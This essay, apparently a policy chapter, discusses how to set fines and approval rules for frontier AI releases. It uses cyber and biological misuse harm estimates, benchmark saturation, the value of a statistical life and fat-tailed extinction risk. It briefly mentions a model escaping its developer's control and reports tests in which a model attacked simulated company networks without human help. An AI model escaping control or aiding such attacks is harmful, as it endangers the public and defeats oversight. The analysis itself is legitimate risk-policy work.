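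Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to the criticism by saying that the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### Why approval still needs an estimate and a penalty

In Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage rule, the regulator compares the expected harm with the benefits twice, first to set the size of the test and then to decide on the release. It needs its own estimate for this, but not the developer's beliefs. The estimate can be rough. In the running example, any figure from 0.4% to 5% would lead to the same decision.

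An approval scheme also needs a penalty for developers that ignore it. *Certified Safe* lists deployment without permission, such as inside the company, as the first challenge for its scheme. A secret public release is nearly impossible, but a developer could use a model for its own research without anyone outside noticing. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI 2026). The SAFE AI Act would require such examination.

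A developer might also show the regulator a model with the safeguard and remove the safeguard after approval. The fine for this could be smaller than the earlier fines if testing made a missing safeguard easier to detect. If approval and later inspections raised the chance of detection from 25% to 80%, the gain-based fine would fall from $400 million to $125 million and the harm-based fine from $2 billion to $625 million.

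Some legislators would go beyond fines. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require permits for work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison and that employees could be banned from the industry for ten years. Penalties on individuals still apply when a company can't pay a fine, but they may also deter employees from reporting violations they took part in.

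An understaffed regulator could make approval close to meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one proposal for federal testing before release, warns that the requirement would be only as strong as the government's testing centre, which would have to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that the other duties would depend on liability for severe harm to give them consequences. It thinks that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right, especially if developers could choose their own assessors and favour the least demanding.

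### Liability only for proven harm

The opposite view starts from the same doubts about forecasting. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies and that society can deal with problems if they arise. He made an exception where there was a compelling case that an invention would do serious harm. Applied to frontier AI, this view means a developer should pay for damage a court can trace to its model, but owe nothing for a disaster that might have happened and didn't. That rules out both the harm-based fine and Weil's punitive damages.

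The people who know the technology best disagree about whether the danger is serious. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's possible threat to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A regulator's estimate of a 1% chance of harm would depend heavily on which of them it asked, whereas a court that rules after harm has occurred can at least measure the damage.

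Waiting also lets everyone learn. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in 2025 that the risks were real but that the only way to address them properly was "to ship product and learn". The economist Joshua Gans formalized this argument in 2024. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, he found that if people learn about AI's social costs by using it, faster adoption may be justified as long as they can reverse it. Both positions count against a fine that stops a release before anyone has learned much from it, though neither Altman nor Gans was discussing penalties.

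Liability only for proven harm still relies on a forecast of harm, which the developer makes when it decides before release how much to spend on preventing damage. That works badly if the developer is as optimistic as the one that put the chance of disaster at a tenth of the regulator's figure.

### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

The best argument against a harm-based fine is that safeguards can destroy some of the benefits that developers cannot charge for, as discussed earlier. A safeguard that blocks dangerous biology questions might also block a useful question from someone working on a vaccine, and patients could lose far more than the developer.

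The fine should account for such losses. In the running example, skipping the safeguard adds $450 million to the expected harm to other people. If skipping it also preserves benefits to other people, the regulator should subtract those benefits from the $450 million before dividing by the 25% chance of detection. The table shows the resulting fine for different amounts of benefit that the safeguard would destroy.

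| Uncaptured benefits the safeguard destroys | Net value of the safeguard to society | Right fine for skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $350 million | $1.8 billion |
| $200 million | $150 million | $1 billion |
| $350 million | $0 | $400 million |
| $450 million | −$100 million | $0 |

(The fine in the top row is $1.8 billion and not $2 billion because it leaves out the $50 million of expected harm that remains even with the safeguard.)

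If the safeguard destroys $350 million in benefits, society gains nothing from it, and the fine is just large enough to leave the developer indifferent about installing it. At $450 million, the lost benefits equal the harm prevented, and society still has to pay $100 million for the safeguard, so there is no case for requiring it. A regulator that imposed the full $2 billion fine anyway would make the developer install it and leave society $100 million worse off. Economists call this over-deterrence. It differs from fining a careful firm by mistake, because the regulator has correctly identified the breach but set too high a price on it.

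These benefits are at least as hard to estimate as the harm. Someone who distrusts a forecast of $450 million in damage should also distrust a forecast of $450 million in lost vaccine research, and developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefits. The objection is also weaker if vetted researchers can use a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic's partners can with Claude Mythos 5, because the safeguard may then preserve most of the benefit while still stopping most criminals. A regulator should therefore ask what each safeguard would block before fining anyone for leaving it out, but it needn't assume that large benefits are at stake.

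### The cost of delay

Approval takes time, and users go without the model's benefits while they wait. The 1938 US drug law gave regulators 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

Suppose users of the model in the running example gain $100 million a month beyond what they pay, and the developer will replace the model on a fixed date, so a delay means fewer months of use. A 60-day review would cost users about $200 million, which is less than the $350 million society gains from the safeguard. A 180-day review would cost them about $600 million, and society would do better to allow the release without the safeguard. The case for requiring approval is weaker still if the developer would have added the safeguard anyway.

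Delay is a strong argument against slow approval but a weak one against fines, because a developer that knows which safeguard the law requires can add it and release the model on its own schedule, without review. Delay is therefore a reason to prefer fines whenever the regulator can name the safeguard in advance.

### Harm that nobody can compensate

Waiting for proof works well for a hacked bank account, because the bank can work out what the thief took and a court can make the developer repay it. Compensation can't bring back someone who has died in a biological attack. The learning argument doesn't help much here either, because Gans's case for faster adoption depends on being able to reverse it. Withdrawing a model can stop a chatbot from giving more bad advice, but a disease that was already spreading would continue to spread after the withdrawal.

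Very large damage may also exceed what the developer can pay. Liability only for proven harm is therefore weakest against disasters like the one in the running example.

Governor Gavin Newsom took roughly this view even as he vetoed SB 1047, a strict California bill, in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. In his veto message, Newsom raised the difficulty of regulating with so little evidence, but he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. California passed the milder SB 53 the following year.

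## How well the ordinary harm of a release can be estimated

Criminals carry out ransomware attacks and online fraud many thousands of times a year, so a regulator pricing an AI model's contribution to these crimes has some records to start from. Those records cover much of the everyday damage an unsafe release might do, but they are little help in estimating the harm from extinction or other disasters that have never happened.

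The regulator needs to estimate the uplift. Suppose a developer releases a model that helps criminals extort money from companies. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Factor | Before the release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 2.5% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $40 million | $79.2 million |

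The uplift is $39.2 million a year. With a 25% chance of detection, the harm-based fine would be about $157 million for each year the model was available. Each factor rises by a quarter or less, but the combined increases almost double the harm.

Errors compound in the same way. If the true figures after the release are all 20% lower than the estimates, the harm is $32 million and the model appears to have reduced crime. If they are all 20% higher, the harm is $164 million and the uplift is $124 million, more than three times the estimate.

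### How SaferAI builds an estimate

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to fill in tables like this one with evidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices to a state stealing missile designs.

Their method has six steps. They choose attacks that are common, realistic and likely to get easier with AI. They split each one into the four factors in the table, and split the chance of success further into stages such as getting into a network and copying its data. They estimate every factor as it stood before attackers made much use of AI. For each factor, they then pick a test of AI ability that might be relevant, and ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could pass the test up to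 a given level. Finally, they combine the answers by computer.

The paper's most detailed scenario involves gangs of about ten experienced criminals who break into small companies, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The paper estimates that, without AI, 10 such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per success, for a total of $102 million a year. The chance of success is low because an attack has to get through every stage. For example, a gang that has broken into one machine has a 65% chance of spreading through the rest of the network, and then an 80% chance of doing enough damage to the files and backups.

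Even these historical figures are uncertain. The damage includes an average ransom of $550,000, which the paper assumes 30% of victims pay, but one security company's data implied an average about four times as high as another's. As a useful check, the paper scales its figures up to all such criminals and gets about $600 million in ransoms a year. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. That is a decent match for inputs this rough, but it tests only the historical figures, not the effect of AI.

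To estimate the effect of AI, the paper relies on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither tests how well a model negotiates a ransom or tricks an employee, so the experts had to guess at those abilities from a model's success at hacking problems.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in between. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, it cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

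For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, a calculation that a computer repeats many times with random inputs. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. After 100,000 rounds, the results show how likely different levels of harm are, given what the experts believe. Because each round uses only one expert's ranges, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high harm estimates.

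### What the models found, and how wide the ranges are

These are the results for ransomware against small companies, using the simulated experts. The lower row assumes that attackers have a model that can solve nearly all of both benchmarks.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
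| A model that solves the benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The top of the range for late 2025 is about 200 times the bottom, and the bottom is roughly a twelfth of the middle. An underestimate that large would cut the fine in the running example from $2 billion to about $170 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $43 million, too little to deter it from skipping a $100 million safeguard.

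A fine should reflect the average harm, which in a distribution this lopsided is far above the most likely value in the middle column. A lognormal curve (a bell curve drawn on a scale of multiples) with the same 5th and 95th percentiles has an average of about $450 million. A regulator that used the most likely figure of $103 million would set the fine at less than a quarter of the right amount.

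The models of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm from amateur phishing rose the most, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing them personal emails. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is believable. But at least part of the fall is an artefact of the method, because they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original no-AI estimates, and trimming the high values lowers the average even if AI changes nothing.

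Murray and colleagues could compare simulated and human experts only on the small-company scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, were sometimes as much as 70% lower than the human experts'. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human estimates of the increase in total harm were in places more than ten times the simulated ones. The figures in the table above may well be too low.

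The human estimates were also flawed, though. One person put a factor at a third of its no-AI value, apparently by overlooking that value, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) is more encouraging about simulated panels, reporting correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between their estimates and benchmark results. This shows that the panels can predict how models perform on tests, which is easier than predicting what criminals will steal.

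The SaferAI team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions for now. It published them so that experts could see where they disagree, and it points to nuclear power as a precedent. The first full study of the probability of reactor accidents, in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and the US nuclear regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the Three Mile Island accident the same year began with seemingly minor faults, the kind the study had found contributed most to the risk.

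This is a good reason to keep building such models, but a poor reason to fine a company based on the first version. A developer that challenged the fine could quote the team's own warning and cite *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which finds "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field. The estimates are better suited to coarser tasks, such as classifying a danger as major, moderate or minor under a penalty policy like the Environmental Protection Agency's.

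### What multiplying four factors leaves out

Fabien, a commenter on SaferAI's summary, doubted that breaking the problem into pieces helps at all. If attacks become more profitable, criminals will attack more often, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. A formula that treats the factors as independent leaves out these responses, which an expert asked directly for the total damage can take into account.

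Suppose half of the 1,200 attackers in the hypothetical example are skilled and make 18 attempts a year with a 4% success rate, while the other half are beginners and make 6 attempts a year with a 1% success rate. The averages are still 12 attempts and 2.5%, but the skilled attackers now account for most of the successes, and the harm rises from $79.2 million to $103 million.

SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that, when asked for a total, each may be imagining a different scenario. Fabien answered that experts who agree on the details but not on the total must disagree about how the details fit together, and that the formula hides this disagreement. He seems right about accuracy. But a penalty also has to survive a challenge, and a developer can contest "200 attempts per gang" much more easily than an expert's overall hunch. The sensible course is to ask experts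 for both the details and the total, and to treat a large gap between the two results as a warning. SaferAI says it would like to do this.

The models also hold defences constant. That probably overstates the harm from a release that helps companies find and fix their own flaws, although Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so estimating a release's total harm would require many more.

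For setting a penalty, the models' most important omission is the effect of safeguards. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, because determined people could still get around the safeguards of the time. The paper suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the hypothetical example, a safeguard that stopped nine in ten attackers from using the AI system would prevent about $35 million of the $39.2 million uplift each year. It would prevent less if the attackers who got through were usually the most skilled. On that benefit alone, the $100 million safeguard in the running example would take nearly three years to pay for itself. Almost all of its value in that example comes from guarding against the rare $50 billion disaster.

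### Newer models have outgrown the tests

SaferAI chose benchmarks that AI could not yet solve, so that it could estimate the effect of better models. Cybench soon became too easy for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team used as its guide to the best models of 2025, had solved 55% of the puzzles its developer tested it on. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 puzzles it was given on each of ten attempts, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best models.

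Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and it can no longer distinguish between models (*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026). The "model that solves the benchmarks" in SaferAI's table was hypothetical in 2025, but a model that solves Cybench now exists. For every factor tied to Cybench, the method therefore gives the same estimate for Mythos Preview as for any stronger later model.

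Benchmark scores have already confused people comparing models. Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, but according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were too close to the maximum to show the difference. As recently as January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* described hacking challenges like those in Cybench as "invaluable" for judging whether a model could create new attacks.

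Harder tests are available, such as ExploitGym. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93 on CVE-Bench but only 25 to 35 on ExploitGym, depending on how long it had. A later Anthropic report on Claude Mythos 5.1 also uses ExploitGym. But every change of benchmark means asking the experts again. Running all nine scenarios with human experts might cost $90,000 and take eight weeks. The cost is trivial beside a $157 million fine, but eight weeks is a long time when a benchmark can go from half solved to fully solved in about six months.

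Tests on simulated company networks may be a better basis for the estimates, because they cover a whole attack instead of one puzzle. Anthropic describes outside testing in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on one such network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks without help. That is close to SaferAI's ransomware scenario and would be useful evidence for the chance of success. But the test networks lacked many of the defences of real ones. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect when attacking. A success rate measured without active monitoring should therefore be lowered before it is used to calculate a fine.

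### Putting a price on deaths

SaferAI counts only economic damage, but an attack that shuts down a hospital can kill people. US agencies put a dollar value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small cuts in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. Much of the evidence comes from wages, because employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs.

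The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency's guidance recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is about $11.5 million at 2024 prices. Unlike wrongful-death damages in most states, these figures include what a life is worth to the person living it.

At the Transportation Department's figure, three extra deaths a year would add $41 million to the hypothetical cyber estimate and more than double the uplift. The $50 billion disaster in the running example equals about 3,650 deaths. The 50 deaths that help define a catastrophe in California's SB 53 come to $685 million, not far from the $1 billion of property damage that the law treats as equally serious.

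A fine should account for deaths, even though people may object to putting any price on a life, because leaving them out would value them at zero. The choice of which agency's value of a life to use matters much less than the other uncertainties. The agencies' figures differ by about a fifth, whereas the range for ransomware losses spans a factor of 200.

### Biological misuse

Estimates of the harm from biological attacks usually start with a forecast. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting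 Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year, or about $16 billion at $13.7 million each. That is more than 400 times the uplift in the hypothetical cyber example. If a regulator accepted even a small part of that figure, biology would account for most of the fine for a model with those abilities, and the careful estimate of ransomware harm would hardly affect the total.

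Past experience does little to confirm the forecast. If the true annual risk had been 1.5% for the past half-century, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would still have been 47%. At 0.3%, it would have been 86%. The absence of such an epidemic therefore rules out very high estimates but can't distinguish between 1.5% and 0.3%, the two that matter here.

Another approach is to measure how much AI helps people with the laboratory work, then estimate how that help changes the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which Righetti and Halstead ask, for example, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza.

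A randomised trial has since tested something close to that first step. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

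This trial is the best evidence so far against large estimates of biological uplift, at least for the models it tested. A rough calculation from the two groups' completion rates puts AI's effect on completion between a fall of 9 percentage points and a rise of 6, so a 10-point rise is unlikely. AI may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also well over a year old, so a regulator pricing a release in late 2026 would need a new trial, and a trial in a real laboratory takes months.

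### How much of the harm belongs to one release

All of these estimates are of AI's effect on total harm, but a fine has to charge one developer for one model. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models, either of which would let criminals cause the $39.2 million of extra harm in the hypothetical example. Each developer can prevent misuse of its own model with a safeguard that costs $10 million a year. Assume for simplicity that the regulator catches every breach.

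If both developers add the safeguard, they spend $20 million to prevent $39.2 million of harm. But if one skips it, criminals can use that developer's model, and the other's safeguard prevents no harm. A regulator that charged each developer only for the harm its own model added would then collect nothing from either, because each could truthfully say that criminals could have used the other's model instead, so both would skip the safeguard.

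Splitting the harm equally works better. If both developers skip the safeguard, each pays $19.6 million. Either can avoid that by spending $10 million on the safeguard, and if only one did, the other would owe the full $39.2 million, so both install it. With four developers, the equal share falls to $9.8 million and none would install the safeguard, but four safeguards would cost $40 million, slightly more than the harm. Murray and colleagues use a more general version of this rule, the Shapley value, to divide the increase in harm among their four factors. It averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of adding them, and it gives identical models equal shares.

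California's SB 53 also partly rules out the excuse, because the law's exclusion for information available elsewhere doesn't apply when the only other source is another AI model.

Real models are rarely identical and don't arrive together. An unsafe release often gives criminals an ability earlier than they would otherwise have had it. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete the simulated company attack, in April 2026. That July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. After British and American government testers had assessed Kimi K3, *Sovereign by necessity* concluded that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help was "no longer confined to a small set of closed models". If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, it might have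 given criminals that ability about three months early. At $39.2 million a year, that would be $9.8 million of harm.

Open weights affect how long a release is responsible for harm. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add a safeguard later. If it does so after six months, the harm in the example stops at $19.6 million. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and users can strip out their safeguards. An open-weight release is therefore responsible for harm until someone else would have released an equally capable open model. If that would have taken 18 months, the harm comes to $58.8 million.

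Once an open model's weights are out, they also reduce the uplift from every later model, open or closed, that is no more capable. A developer that skips a safeguard the following year can fairly argue that criminals already had the same help for free. That argument doesn't apply to anything its model can do that the open one can't, and the best closed models have kept advancing.

A regulator can't settle such disputes by watching crime levels after a release. Global ransom payments fell by about 36% in 2024, a drop of roughly $450 million, for reasons that had little to do with any one AI model. An uplift of $39.2 million would be too small to detect against a change of that size. The effect of a single release will be visible only if it is very large or if investigators can trace individual attacks to the model, so most fines will have to be based on estimates that nobody can check afterwards.

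## What catastrophic and extinction risk does to the estimate

A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction has an expected harm of $82 billion, if the regulator values each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at $10 million. Extinction Bounties uses this calculation to show how extinction risk affects the harm-based formula. If skipping the safeguard in the running example added such a risk, then with a 25% chance of detection, it would add $328 billion to the $2 billion fine for all other harms.

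The sum is less strange than it looks, because the $10 million figure comes from what people pay for small reductions in risk. At a risk of one in a million, it amounts to $10 a person. Many of the 8.2 billion people counted could not afford even that, so applying an American figure to everyone raises the total. But an American regulator that counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States would still get $3.4 billion, almost seven times the expected harm in the rest of the example.

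| Added chance of extinction | Expected harm | Fine for that harm alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $82 million | $328 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $820 million | $3.28 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $8.2 billion | $32.8 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $82 billion | $328 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $820 billion | $3.28 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | $32.8 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $82 trillion | $328 trillion |

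Extinction adds more to the expected harm in the example than everything else once its probability exceeds about one in 160 million. A $100 million safeguard would be worth its cost if it lowered that probability by just over one in a billion, but nobody can measure a probability that small. The calculation has little meaning for very large risks, because at a 10% chance of extinction it assumes that the average person would pay $1 million to remove the risk, which is more than most people own.

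### How far informed estimates disagree

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about AI worked together on the question of whether it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

These forecasts cover all AI for the rest of the century, but a fine applies to one release. If we crudely assume that the catastrophe is extinction and that the risk is spread evenly over 1,000 frontier releases, the sceptics' figure implies a risk of 1.2 in a million per release and a fine of $394 billion. The concerned group's figure implies a fine of $65.6 trillion.

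Splitting the risk evenly across releases is surely wrong, because much of it probably comes from models far more capable than today's. But even using the sceptics' estimate of the total risk, extinction would dominate the fine unless one release accounted for less than about a 200,000th of that total.

The fine can still be very large if the estimate leaves out extinction and counts only lesser catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 10%. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 820 million people, a loss of $8.2 quadrillion at $10 million per life. Even a one-in-a-million chance of it would add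 $32.8 billion to the fine.

The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Smaller disasters like these would give regulators better evidence about the running example's $50 billion disaster, but they might reveal little about whether the chance of the worst outcomes is one in a million or one in a thousand.

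### Fat tails

Treating extinction as a single extra outcome leaves out the many possible disasters between $50 billion in damage and the end of humanity. Suppose the chance of at least $50 billion in damage is 1%, and each tenfold rise in damage divides that chance by a fixed number. The table counts no harm above $82 quadrillion, the value of everyone alive.

| Each tenfold rise in damage divides the chance by | Chance of the maximum harm | Expected harm |
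|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 210 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 164 million | $7.7 billion |
| 3.2 | 1 in 128,000 | $1.3 trillion |

The chance of a $50 billion disaster is the same in all three rows, but the expected harm in the third is more than 800 times that in the first. Without the maximum, the expected harm in the second and third rows would be infinite.

Economists call a tail thin if probabilities in it fall exponentially or faster, and fat if they fall more slowly. All three rows have fat tails. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of global warming that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed forecast and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. Someone who checked the two forecasts only against ordinary outcomes would have trouble telling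 them apart.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails are hard to avoid and can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. He called this result the dismal theorem.

Suppose that future changes in consumption follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, but that nobody knows how wide the curve is. Forecasters have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Even if those observations suggest a narrow curve, a wide one could have produced them by luck, so forecasters should average over curves of different widths. The wide curves supply nearly all of the extreme outcomes and give the average fat tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin, because extreme disasters hardly ever appear in the data.

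The argument also depends on how much people value extra consumption when they have almost none. Economists often assume that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to someone whose consumption halves, and 10,000 times as valuable after a 99% loss. As consumption approaches zero, this value rises without limit. With fat tails, it rises faster than the probability of such a loss falls, so the average value over all outcomes is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything it has now to secure a little extra consumption in the future.

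Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally, and removed it by setting a minimum level of consumption, derived from something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. The estimate is then finite, but it depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. Weitzman thought the only legitimate solution was strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. A regulator has that knowledge for a model that can only empty certain bank accounts, but not for one that might help start a pandemic.

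### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected to the idea that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, they should pay no matter how small the chance of a collision. Real societies, however, accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

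Nordhaus also showed that fat tails produce the infinity only if people are sufficiently averse to risk. In a simplified version of the theorem, the coefficient of risk aversion must be at least one more than a number that measures how quickly the tail thins. Nordhaus estimated that number from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. A value of 3 would require risk aversion of at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than economists normally observe.

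That is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of Nordhaus's estimates for the worst disasters are about 2.3. That would require risk aversion of only 3.3, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives as usual in macroeconomics and finance. The data also come from wars, revolutions and oil slumps, none of which caused human extinction.

Nordhaus's test for whether tails matter is more useful to a regulator. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis, including rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance settles down, they can use it in the building code. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy.

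In the running example, the decision to require the safeguard passes this test because adding rarer disasters only strengthens the case for it. The harm-based fine fails because it keeps growing as rarer disasters are added. A regulator can therefore be confident that the safeguard should be required without knowing the right fine for omitting it.

Nordhaus adds that a disaster matters to a policy only if the policy can affect it. A filter on biology questions would do nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control, so the fine for omitting the filter should not include the risk of an escape. This could remove much of the extinction risk from many fines. Nordhaus still listed "robotic enslavement" among the tail events that deserve attention.

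Pindyck replied by limiting how valuable an extra dollar can become. Expected losses are then finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed forecast can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may assign more probability to moderately bad outcomes. In Pindyck's main example, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at any level of warming up to nearly 10°C. If the value keeps rising well beyond that, the fat-tailed forecast justifies more. The answer therefore still depends on where someone sets the limit, as Weitzman argued.

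Pindyck also points out that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. If there were 12, and society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each one alone, the total would be an impossible 120%. For the same reason, the amounts society would pay to avoid AI catastrophe, nuclear war and pandemics separately can't simply be added together, although a $100 million safeguard is far below the limit set by GDP.

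### How much Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death.

In the main case, Jones assumes a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now and gives no weight to people born later. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

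| Change to the main case | Recommended spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was low or spending would have done little to reduce it.

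These percentages look too high for the benefits. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 a person at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. In return, each person's chance of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it included the cost of all ten, the optimal spending in the main case would be zero, and spending would become worthwhile only at an extinction risk of about 2.4%.

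The mistake, if it is one, does not weaken the case for cheap safeguards, because Jones assumes that reducing the risk is extremely expensive. A developer that can cut the chance of extinction by one in a million for $100 million should do so, even if no government would be wise to spend a tenth of GDP on reducing the risk.

### Counting people not yet born

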